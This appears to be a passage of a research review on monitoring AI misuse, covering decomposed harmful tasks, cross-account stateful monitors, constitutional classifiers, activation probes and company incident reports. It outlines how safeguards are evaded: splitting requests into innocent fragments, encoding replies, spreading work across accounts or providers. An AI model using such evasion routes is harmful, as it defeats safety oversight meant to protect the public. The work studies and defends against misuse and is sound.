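The monitor with the best AUC has a recall of 96% at a false-positive rate of 10%, so it is 9.6 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one. In the Bayesian example, a flag would raise the odds from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, which is less than two of the clues would raise them together. A reviewer would have to read about a thousand flagged conversations to find one harmful one.

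A stricter threshold would help, but the scores often made one impossible. Pramod and colleagues tried a limit of 2% on three main Gemma 4 monitors, for both split-up tasks and prompt injection. In five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type, no threshold met that limit.

#### Simulated conversations

Only the users' requests in the decomposition transcripts came from DecomposedHarm. Gemma 4 wrote everything the agent said and made up the results of its tools, so no email was sent and no program ran. Gemma 4 was also given the harmful goal, which helped it interpret ambiguous requests but sometimes led it to act on the goal too soon. A monitor might have used these early actions as hints of the goal.

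To check this, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful transcripts without seeing the goal. The monitor's AUC over the first eight messages hardly changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This suggests that knowledge of the goal was not making harmful transcripts much easier to recognise, but invented tool results could still do so if they differ from real ones.

The timing results also depend on a language model, Claude Opus 5, which labelled where the harm began. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, and the timing results exclude those. When a model from another company labelled 40 transcripts, it chose the same message in 27. The median window is only ten messages long, so a label that is off by a few messages can make a good flag count as a bad one.

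### Hateful stories made of innocent pictures

A meaning can be split across pictures in the same way. For example, one drawing might show a boy beside a full biscuit tin, and the next might show him looking pleased beside an empty one. A viewer would need both drawings to suspect that he ate the biscuits.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, adapted 55 hateful stories from 4chan posts into sequences of two to five image requests, in English and Chinese. Each request described an ordinary-looking scene. Five image generators rarely refused the requests, and most of the finished stories conveyed the hateful meaning.

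The researchers also wrote a harmless version of every story, keeping much of the setting and the characters but changing what made it hateful, so a detector can't pass by flagging certain people or places. The image tests used 969 hateful picture sets and 990 harmless ones, and the test of the request monitor used 110 sequences of each kind.

| Detector | What it received | Recall | False-positive rate |
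|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate pictures | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | Pictures joined into one | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q16, an image-safety classifier | Pictures joined into one | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Separate pictures | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini, describing the story before judging it | Pictures joined into one | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini, checking after each new request | All written requests so far | 97.3% | 1.8% |

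Llama Guard 4 received every picture but missed nearly all the stories, much as its predecessor missed most of the tasks in *AgentHazard*. Gemini, a general-purpose model, did far better with the same pictures. On the joined pictures, asking it to describe the story first raised its recall from 66.7% to 80.2% and reduced false alarms. Describing the story probably made it connect the pictures before judging it.

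The monitor that read the requests did best, and it could stop a story before the generator drew the last picture. It also had an easier job, partly because in some stories a character's closing remark completes the hateful meaning, and the request contains that remark in plain text. The stories are also short and cover a narrow range of harms, which the monitor was instructed to look for, whereas a monitor for an AI agent has to consider many possible goals over dozens of messages.

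The false-positive rate is also uncertain. The monitor wrongly flagged two of 110 harmless sequences, so the true rate could plausibly range from about 0.2% to 6%, and the 110 sequences were only 55 stories in two languages. In a version of the test where the user supplied the first picture, the monitor caught 92.6% of the hateful stories and wrongly flagged none of the 990 harmless ones, but those 990 were variations on the same 55 stories with different languages, drawing styles and image generators. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test longer conversations or other kinds of harm.

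Reading the requests works only if one monitor has all of them. If someone makes each picture through a different account, no single conversation contains the full history. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem by monitoring many conversations together. A social media platform that receives the finished story usually has only the pictures, and the best method for judging the pictures alone missed about a fifth of the hateful stories.

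## Harmful tasks split across conversations, accounts and models

A monitor that rereads a whole conversation can still miss a harmful task split across several. Each new chatbot conversation usually starts without a record of the earlier ones, but the user remembers them all and can put the answers together. Similarly, if one of Anna's friends had asked about Saturday in a private conversation, and others had arranged the chairs and the cake in two more, Anna could not have found the plan by rereading the group chat.

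Database designers faced this problem decades ago. Suppose a company lets its staff ask for the total salary of any group of at least five people. Someone asks for the total for a team of ten, which is £412,000, and then the total for the nine members other than Ben, which is £371,000. Neither total reveals anyone's pay, but the difference is Ben's salary, £41,000. Methods that stop people from working out protected facts from permitted answers are called inference control.

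Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much, since both groups were large. An auditing program does better. It treats each total T as an equation,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀x₁₀ = T,

where xᵢ is a person's salary and aᵢ is 1 if that person is in the group and 0 if not. Before answering, the program checks whether adding and subtracting the equations it has already answered would isolate a single xᵢ. It would give out either of the two totals, but not both.

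The auditor needs a complete record of the questions asked. If it keeps a separate record for each member of staff, two colleagues can each ask for one total and compare the answers. If the payroll office answers one question and the pension fund answers the other, each office's auditor has a record of only one question, which is acceptable by itself.

The company could instead add a random error to every total. With a standard deviation of £5,000 per total, the difference would be off by about £7,000, so it would give only a rough estimate of Ben's salary. But if the program draws a new error each time, someone who asks both questions 100 times and averages the answers can reduce the error to about £700, so the protection has to limit what all the answers reveal together.

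### Measuring what many answers give away

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares today's AI filters to early attempts to protect privacy by deleting names from records. Those attempts failed because a combination of ordinary details, such as a birthday and a postcode, can identify one person. Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise so that no one person's data affects the answers much.

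The paper applies the same thinking to dangerous knowledge. Let p be the probability that someone gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p′ log(p′ / p).

Suppose Anna has become suspicious and starts asking her friends innocent questions. If her belief that the party is on Saturday rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 (using natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, also a ninefold increase, the leakage is only about 0.02, because she still thinks Saturday is very unlikely. This is why the formula multiplies the logarithm by p′.

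The measure applies to everything Anna has heard, whereas most safety tests check each reply separately for harm. In tests using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, Glukhov and colleagues found that answers to harmless-looking questions could together leak a lot of forbidden knowledge while seldom triggering a guard model.

#### The bound and its price

Suppose a safety mechanism guarantees that a single answer leaks at most ε on average, whoever asks and whatever they ask. The paper proves that k answers then leak at most

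kε + D,

where D is the extra information that comes from how the answers depend on one another. D is zero if the answers are independent given what the asker already believed. The two salary totals show why it can't always be ignored, since each says little about Ben and nearly all the information comes from combining them.

One mechanism that meets the guarantee gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. Here t is ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing possible answer, capped at 1. Suppose an operator wants total leakage of no more than 1 over 100 questions, D is zero, and the most revealing answer leaks 0.5. Then ε is 0.01 and t is 0.02, so the model answers one question in fifty on average, and honest users get 2% of the usefulness they would otherwise have had.

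Glukhov and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how useful any mechanism with this guarantee can be. The limit is lower when an honest user's subject is closer to the forbidden one, so a biology student would lose more than someone asking about cooking.

Nobody could run the mechanism exactly as described, because the operator would need to know what every possible asker already believes, which is feasible on a multiple-choice test and hardly anywhere else. The bound is also a worst case, and the real leakage may be far smaller. The bound further assumes that the mechanism ignores earlier answers, since the asker can always open a new conversation. A mechanism with a memory could, like the salary auditor, answer freely at first and refuse only when the combined answers start to reveal too much.

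### Keeping a record of each user

A stateful monitor has such a memory. To test one, researchers need harmful tasks that are worth splitting up. If a freely available model without safeguards can already do the task, nobody has much reason to trick a safer one into helping. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore measure uplift,

Δ = r(attack) − r(weak),

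where r(weak) is the share of tasks that a weak, unguarded model completes alone and r(attack) is the share completed with a strong model's unwitting help.

GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidate questions. Strong models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of these, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. The final set has 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, plus some on cybersecurity. Splitting the biology questions into innocent-looking parts produced substantial uplift from most of the strong models tested.

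In the detection test, monitors had to distinguish parts of these refused questions from parts of similar questions that leading models answer. The stateful monitor scores every message, keeps the 30 most suspicious from each user's history of up to 400, and has a language model read those together.

| Monitor | AUC on single messages | AUC with a record of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.60 | – |
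| Llama Guard 3, trained further on such messages | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The record helped the larger model much more, presumably because the model still has to identify what the 30 messages have in common. The single-message scores understate performance, since part of a refused question can be harmless on its own. The "safe" messages also covered closely related science, which makes them harder to distinguish from the parts of refused questions than ordinary traffic would be.

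Harmless messages can take up the 30 places in the record. If one in fifty scores higher than a typical harmful step, 1,500 harmless messages are enough to fill it. Brown and colleagues found that a large volume of harmless messages still caused many more false alarms with every monitor they tried.

#### A checklist of components

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, record what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the user looked. Experts first list the components that each harmful project needs. For a surprise party, the list might be a date, a venue, a cake, decorations and an excuse for getting Anna there. A language model reads only the assistant's replies in each conversation and marks each component 1 if it appears and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor then combines the conversations, keeping a 1 wherever any of them has one:

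| | Date | Venue | Cake | Decorations | Excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second conversation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third conversation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User's total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This user has three of the five components, and the monitor raises a flag if that share passes a threshold. In principle, repeated requests, small talk and false explanations of the user's purpose don't change the share.

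The researchers compared three monitors on 336 scenarios, all using the same language model:

| What the monitor judges | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 96% | 45% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all conversations | 95% | 72% |
| The components obtained in all conversations | about 95% | 75% |

Most of the gain comes from simply combining conversations. The checklist's further lead of three points could easily be chance, since it amounts to about five scenarios if half of the 336 were attacks. The evidence for the checklist is stronger when a user's history contains many copies of the same messages. With 25 copies, its recall was 66%, compared with 43% for the second monitor.

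A precision of 95% on an evenly balanced test implies a false-positive rate of roughly 4%. If one user in 10,000 were misusing the model, about one flag in 500 would be correct. Ticks on the checklist also never expire, so an honest programmer could collect many of them through unrelated requests over several years. An operator would probably have to let old entries expire, which would help attackers who are willing to wait.

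Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, and their monitor can't recognise a project that no expert has listed. Virus scanners that look for known patterns have the same weakness.

### Linking different accounts

The accuracy of a user's record depends on how well the operator can tell which conversations belong to that user. An account number is the simplest way to link conversations, but one person can open many accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest using identifiers that are harder to get many of, such as payment methods, IP addresses (which identify an internet connection) and device fingerprints (combinations of settings that distinguish one machine from another). These identifiers can also link unrelated people, such as those at a university where everyone shares a few IP addresses.

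Brown and colleagues point out that changing accounts takes effort and money and may itself look unusual. Providers could make it harder with identity checks like those banks use, though this would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy.

A monitor can also link accounts by what people ask. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a system that does this while the conversations are still going on:

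1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. A second program turns the request and its context into a list of numbers and compares it with clusters of earlier requests from all accounts. The request joins the most similar cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and drops duplicates.
4. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious entries, a language model reads them together and decides whether to block the request.

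Comparing a request with the average of each cluster is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. About 99% of the simulated traffic had almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid split-up hacking tasks among harmless conversations, most of them with coding agents. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81–87% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.4–3.1%, while an ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both with a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. For the system, that meant interrupting about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. The system's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a real service surely has far more than a hundred harmless conversations per attack.

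Clustering by similarity also requires the pieces to resemble one another. A request for folding chairs has little in common with a request for a cake, unless both mention the same date or address. The researchers believe that the pieces of a hacking task share subtle features because they serve the same goal. This may be less true of a project that combines unrelated subjects.

Six testers with full access to the system spent two months trying to defeat it, using 1,159 user IDs. In early versions, related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version checks several clusters at once. The testers also found that the system caught many ordinary attempts to get round a model's safeguards, because people reused versions of the same attempt in different accounts. The system flagged a request more often when there was more related activity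 in other conversations, but more activity within the same conversation made little difference after the first few thousand tokens.

### Evidence from companies' investigations

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known account of a real campaign published by an AI company. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, and it broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and kept track of the overall plan itself. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

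Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. Its investigators also had evidence that no single task would contain. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is more than people could type. It also sent Claude much more data than Claude produced in text, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files. Anthropic cites both facts as evidence that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, but doesn't say whether either helped it detect the operation. After the detection, the company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

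Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic didn't publish how many accounts the group used, how long it had been active before detection, or how many innocent customers the same alarm flagged. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* credits Anthropic with having pieced together evidence from separate sessions. That is plausible, but Anthropic's full report doesn't explain how its investigators linked the sessions. Such reports also can't be used to estimate recall, because they cover only campaigns that were detected.

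#### Reports from 2026

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. The report covers only the most notable and novel operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so it doesn't show how common such misuse is.

In one case, criminals stole an API key, a password that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who linked those requests by account would have traced them to the victim of the theft. A sudden change in how the key was used might have been a better clue than its owner's identity.

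Influence campaigns show even more clearly why a provider may need to look at several accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. Accounts in one cluster wrote comments claiming that data centres raise families' electricity bills. Many people sincerely believe this, and a comment saying so breaks no rule. OpenAI objected to the covert coordination, which isn't a property of any one comment.

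A similar problem arises with distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. A few million answers on all subjects may be very valuable to a competitor, even though a single answer about cake recipes is worth nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying its models.

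Investigations can start without an automatic monitor. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led the company to a much larger operation, which included a website with misattributed academic work and an index that praised Russia's "sovereignty". These investigations show that people can connect the pieces once they have a reason to look, but they are weaker evidence that a monitor can detect the activity that gives them that reason.

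### Pieces held by different companies

When a harmful task is split across different companies' models, each company sees only part of it, just as the payroll office and the pension fund in the salary example each had half of the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Earlier work by Erik Jones and colleagues, on which Brown and colleagues build, showed that people can carry out harmful tasks by combining models that are each safe alone.

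A case from October 2026 illustrates how little one company may see. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign built around a fake think tank. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to make the campaign's public content. They also connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location and make IP addresses less useful for linking accounts.

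OpenAI was lucky to have the internal reports, because they described the operation, though people who write to a superior have reason to exaggerate their success. A company that had only translated a few paragraphs for the same group might have found nothing odd.

Anthropic says that it shared intelligence from its cases with the authorities and with industry partners where appropriate. Such sharing helps other companies recognise a known group, but it usually happens after someone has found enough evidence to investigate. Suppose the five independent clues from the earlier calculation are split between two companies. The company with two clues would put the probability of harm at 0.25%, and the company with three would put it at 1.2%. With all five clues they would put it at 24%, but neither has much reason to contact the other.

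Isak and Dressman kept each simulated attack within one family of models. They expect attacks spread over several families to succeed more often, but left detecting such attacks to future work. Some pieces may also leave no record with any company, since anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer. In the scenario that Brown and colleagues tested, a weak, locally run model splits up the task and later assembles the answers. Even if the companies pooled all their records, they could still lack both the original request and the finished result.

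## Monitors that read the whole exchange and the model's internal state

An AI company can find harm much more easily within a single conversation. It has both the request and the reply, and because it runs the model, it can also read the numbers the model computes in between. Anthropic has described in two papers how a monitor can use all three. The filters in these papers protect Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

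These monitors are designed to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, where one strategy works on nearly every question in a subject. A dangerous project usually takes many steps, so an occasional answer gives a beginner little help. If each of ten necessary answers has an independent 60% chance of getting through, all ten get through only 0.6% of the time.

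### Training filters from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category on the list, and then writes replies to them.
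2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates, rewords and disguises the examples, so that the same meaning occurs in many forms. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. The researchers train two classifiers on these examples, along with harmless requests collected from contractors.

When a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate fresh examples without waiting for people to collect and label real ones.

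The input classifier checks the request and learns to block attempts to agree on a code for the reply. The output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Because one high estimate is enough to stop the reply, the training gradually shifts from judging the estimate at each token to judging the highest estimate so far.

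#### The red-team results

In the first test, 183 active participants tried to defeat a prototype by getting it to answer ten forbidden questions, and they could win up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent a total of 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded each answer by how many details it shared with answers from an unguarded model.

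None of the 113 reports described a strategy that got all ten questions answered with at least half the unguarded model's detail. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply.

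The prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a second version, aimed at chemical weapons, with a smaller model and many more harmless categories. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant. It increased computation by 23.7%. In automated tests on new kinds of jailbreak, it blocked more than 95% of attempts, whereas Claude's own training blocked 14%.

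The two sets of results come from different systems. The system that withstood thousands of hours of red teaming refused 44% of traffic. The one that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points had been tested only against automated attacks.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic also let the public attack a version that covered chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was harder on the system than real use would be, because participants got instant grades and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

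### Two weaknesses of separate checks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They first tested the old design further and found two weaknesses. A sender could split harmful content into innocent-looking fragments scattered through a long input, and the model would put them together. A sender could also have the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to a classifier that did not see the request.

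The second weakness resembles the private code that Anna's friends used for her party, except that when a user agrees on a code with an AI model, the agreement is in the conversation. A classifier that receives the request and the reply together can find that agreement.

Disguises of this sort also make the model's answers worse, so the sender loses something by using them, as with algospeak. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of very difficult science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between those two scores suggests, though, that a determined sender could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

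### Judging the request and reply together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two checks with one exchange classifier. It judges the request alone, then judges the reply in small batches as the model writes it, each time with the request included. They reused an input classifier for this, without special training.

A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

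Two vulnerabilities is a small number to base a conclusion on. If the designs were equally secure, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. However, the attack times also favor the exchange classifier. Four strategies got all eight questions past the old design, after an average of 27 hours' work by the red teamers' own estimates. Only one strategy got all eight past the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

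The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, because a larger model now checked the replies.

### Escalating the suspicious cases

The next version first ran all traffic through an exchange classifier about a third the size of the main one, which then checked only the roughly 10% that the smaller classifier flagged. The smaller classifier's false alarms used some extra computation but didn't cause refusals, so the team could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

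This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated main classifier, with its newer model and more efficient software, alone cut compute by a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it still checked every exchange.

Red teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. Nobody in the bounty programme found a strategy that got answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so a good result in a bounty programme is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

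### A probe for the first stage

An activation probe makes the first stage far cheaper. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for later layers to use. The operator has to compute these anyway. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

pₜ = σ(w·ψₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

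Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all layers at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The probability of harm is 50% when the total z is 0, about 95% when z is 3, and about 5% when z is −3.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

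#### Training on labels for whole conversations

A probe that scored each token separately would often raise an alarm over one odd word, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. In use, they replaced this with a running average, which requires storing only one number.

The labels caused a subtler problem, because they apply to whole exchanges while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same question about cakes, and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, although asking about cakes is harmless. The researchers instead gave each position in an exchange its own weight in the training,

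weightₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at position t and the sum runs over all positions. If three positions have scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a conversation labelled harmless, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so the training corrects it strongly. This suits a monitor that can stop a reply with a single alarm.

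On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the main one, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. Reading fewer layers made it worse.

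### The combined score

The probe also improved the final decision. Its scores differed more from the main classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores did from each other, so combining it with the main classifier corrected more mistakes.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier. For those exchanges, the system computes

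z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the probe gives a suspicious exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the reply continues. If the classifier gives it −1, the probe's score still raises the combined score to 0.65, and the system stops the reply.

| Design | Cost compared with the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
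|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then main one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and main classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The finished system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

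The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the table shows that the researchers' own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the finished one. Most of the improvement in refusals evidently didn't come from the probe or joint judgement.

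#### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and found no universal jailbreak. In this test, a universal jailbreak had to get all eight forbidden questions answered, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, as graded by language models. The one high-risk vulnerability they found, after 30 hours, must have succeeded on six or seven of the questions. The paper elsewhere defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of questions, and this vulnerability might meet that definition.

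The result also provides little evidence about a person who needs only one answer, or who uses a different strategy for each question. With one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the old design's rate. The evidence that the new system uses less compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure, though all the security results favor it.

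### Google DeepMind's probes for long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind. The probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell apart from the questions that programmers and security staff ask every day. The probes read the model's activations on the user's input, including earlier turns of a conversation, but the study didn't test them on replies.

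The standard probes failed on Gemini's long prompts, which can reach about a million tokens. A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole text. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which ten score 8 and the rest score −2. The average is −1.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The researchers' preferred probe computes an average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, which here is 8. It also learns which tokens within a run should count most.

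The first three columns of figures in the table show the percentage of attacks missed, and the last shows the percentage of long harmless prompts wrongly flagged. In the "reworded" attacks, a language model hid the request in a story.

| Classifier | Long prompts | Several turns | Reworded | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
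| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Same probe, using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 44.0 |
| Preferred probe, highest run of ten | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for a verdict | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The third row shows why a monitor can't just use the highest-scoring tokens. In a text with hundreds of thousands of tokens, a few will nearly always look suspicious. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

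The preferred probe had an overall error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and was more than 10,000 times cheaper. The researchers' error measure gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, so a probe can have a low overall error and still miss over 40% of reworded attacks.

Kramár and colleagues got better results by combining the two. Their cascade has two thresholds:

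- If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, it allows the request.
- If the score is above the upper threshold, it flags the request at once.
- If the score is in between, it asks the language model.

Anthropic's system, by contrast, sends even the most suspicious exchanges to the second classifier. When Google's cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

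The findings helped Google deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### How much of a reply a monitor needs

Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply while the model is writing it. Mishra and colleagues tested how early a monitor can judge a reply. They trained five classifiers on complete replies, then gave them only the first 10%, 20% and so on of a reply.

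They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and would be about 0.036 for random guessing, because only 3.6% of the exchanges were harmful. The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 3, scored 0.05 with the prompt alone, about 0.78 with the first 30% of the reply and 0.885 with all of it. With the first 30%, the five classifiers reached roughly 85–95% of their scores on full replies.

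The opening of a reply often shows whether the model is refusing or complying, which the prompt alone can't show. Of 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful reply from at least one of seven models, but only 18 got one from all seven.

Mishra and colleagues didn't run a complete monitor that decides at each point whether to let a reply continue, so they can't say how many harmless replies it would interrupt or how much harmful text would reach the user before it stopped a reply. They also tested only single-message prompts on fairly small open models. An operator could hold back the opening of each reply until the first check, with a short delay. A sender who knew about the check could try to get past it by asking for a harmless introduction, which is a reason to keep checking until the reply ends, as Anthropic does.

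### Starting from the topic

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's two-stage system starts with a fast classifier that determines only whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and if it does, a check that uses more compute follows. In some domains, this second check is a reasoning model that works through a written policy before giving a verdict. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get harmful content past the safeguards.

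A topic is easier to recognise than a purpose, and a request usually keeps its topic when someone rewords it politely or puts it in a story. But harmless questions on the same topic, such as biology homework, also go to the second check, which takes more compute. Like any first stage, the topic classifier must also be able to recognise disguised requests. No published test compares OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's on the same attacks, so it is hard to say which misses more of them.

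### What joint judgement still misses

A classifier that reads the whole exchange still can't detect a private code that the conversation doesn't explain, and it has no record of pieces that the user collected through other accounts.

A probe may detect traces of a disguised request that the model has decoded, and the theorem about fast external filters doesn't apply to probes. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, but the red teaming tested the probe and the classifier together, so it doesn't show how well the probe would resist an attack aimed specifically at it.

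The probe can use only what the model has computed. If a model answers a question about folding chairs without connecting it to a party, its activations may contain nothing about a party. A probe could then miss a harmful task split into harmless steps for the same reason the model didn't refuse it. Google's test doesn't show whether this happens, because its multi-turn attacks became openly malicious before the end.

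All these monitors are also narrow. Anthropic's red teaming covered weapons, and Google's main results cover cyberattacks. A classifier trained on one list of restricted content may not catch fraud or a harassment campaign. Even within the list, harmful requests are hard to separate from harmless ones. In the first red-teaming programme, many of the highest-scoring answers came from harmless-sounding requests close to the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the grader greatly overrated the usefulness of these answers because it had trouble telling general knowledge from practical help.

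### The position in late 2026

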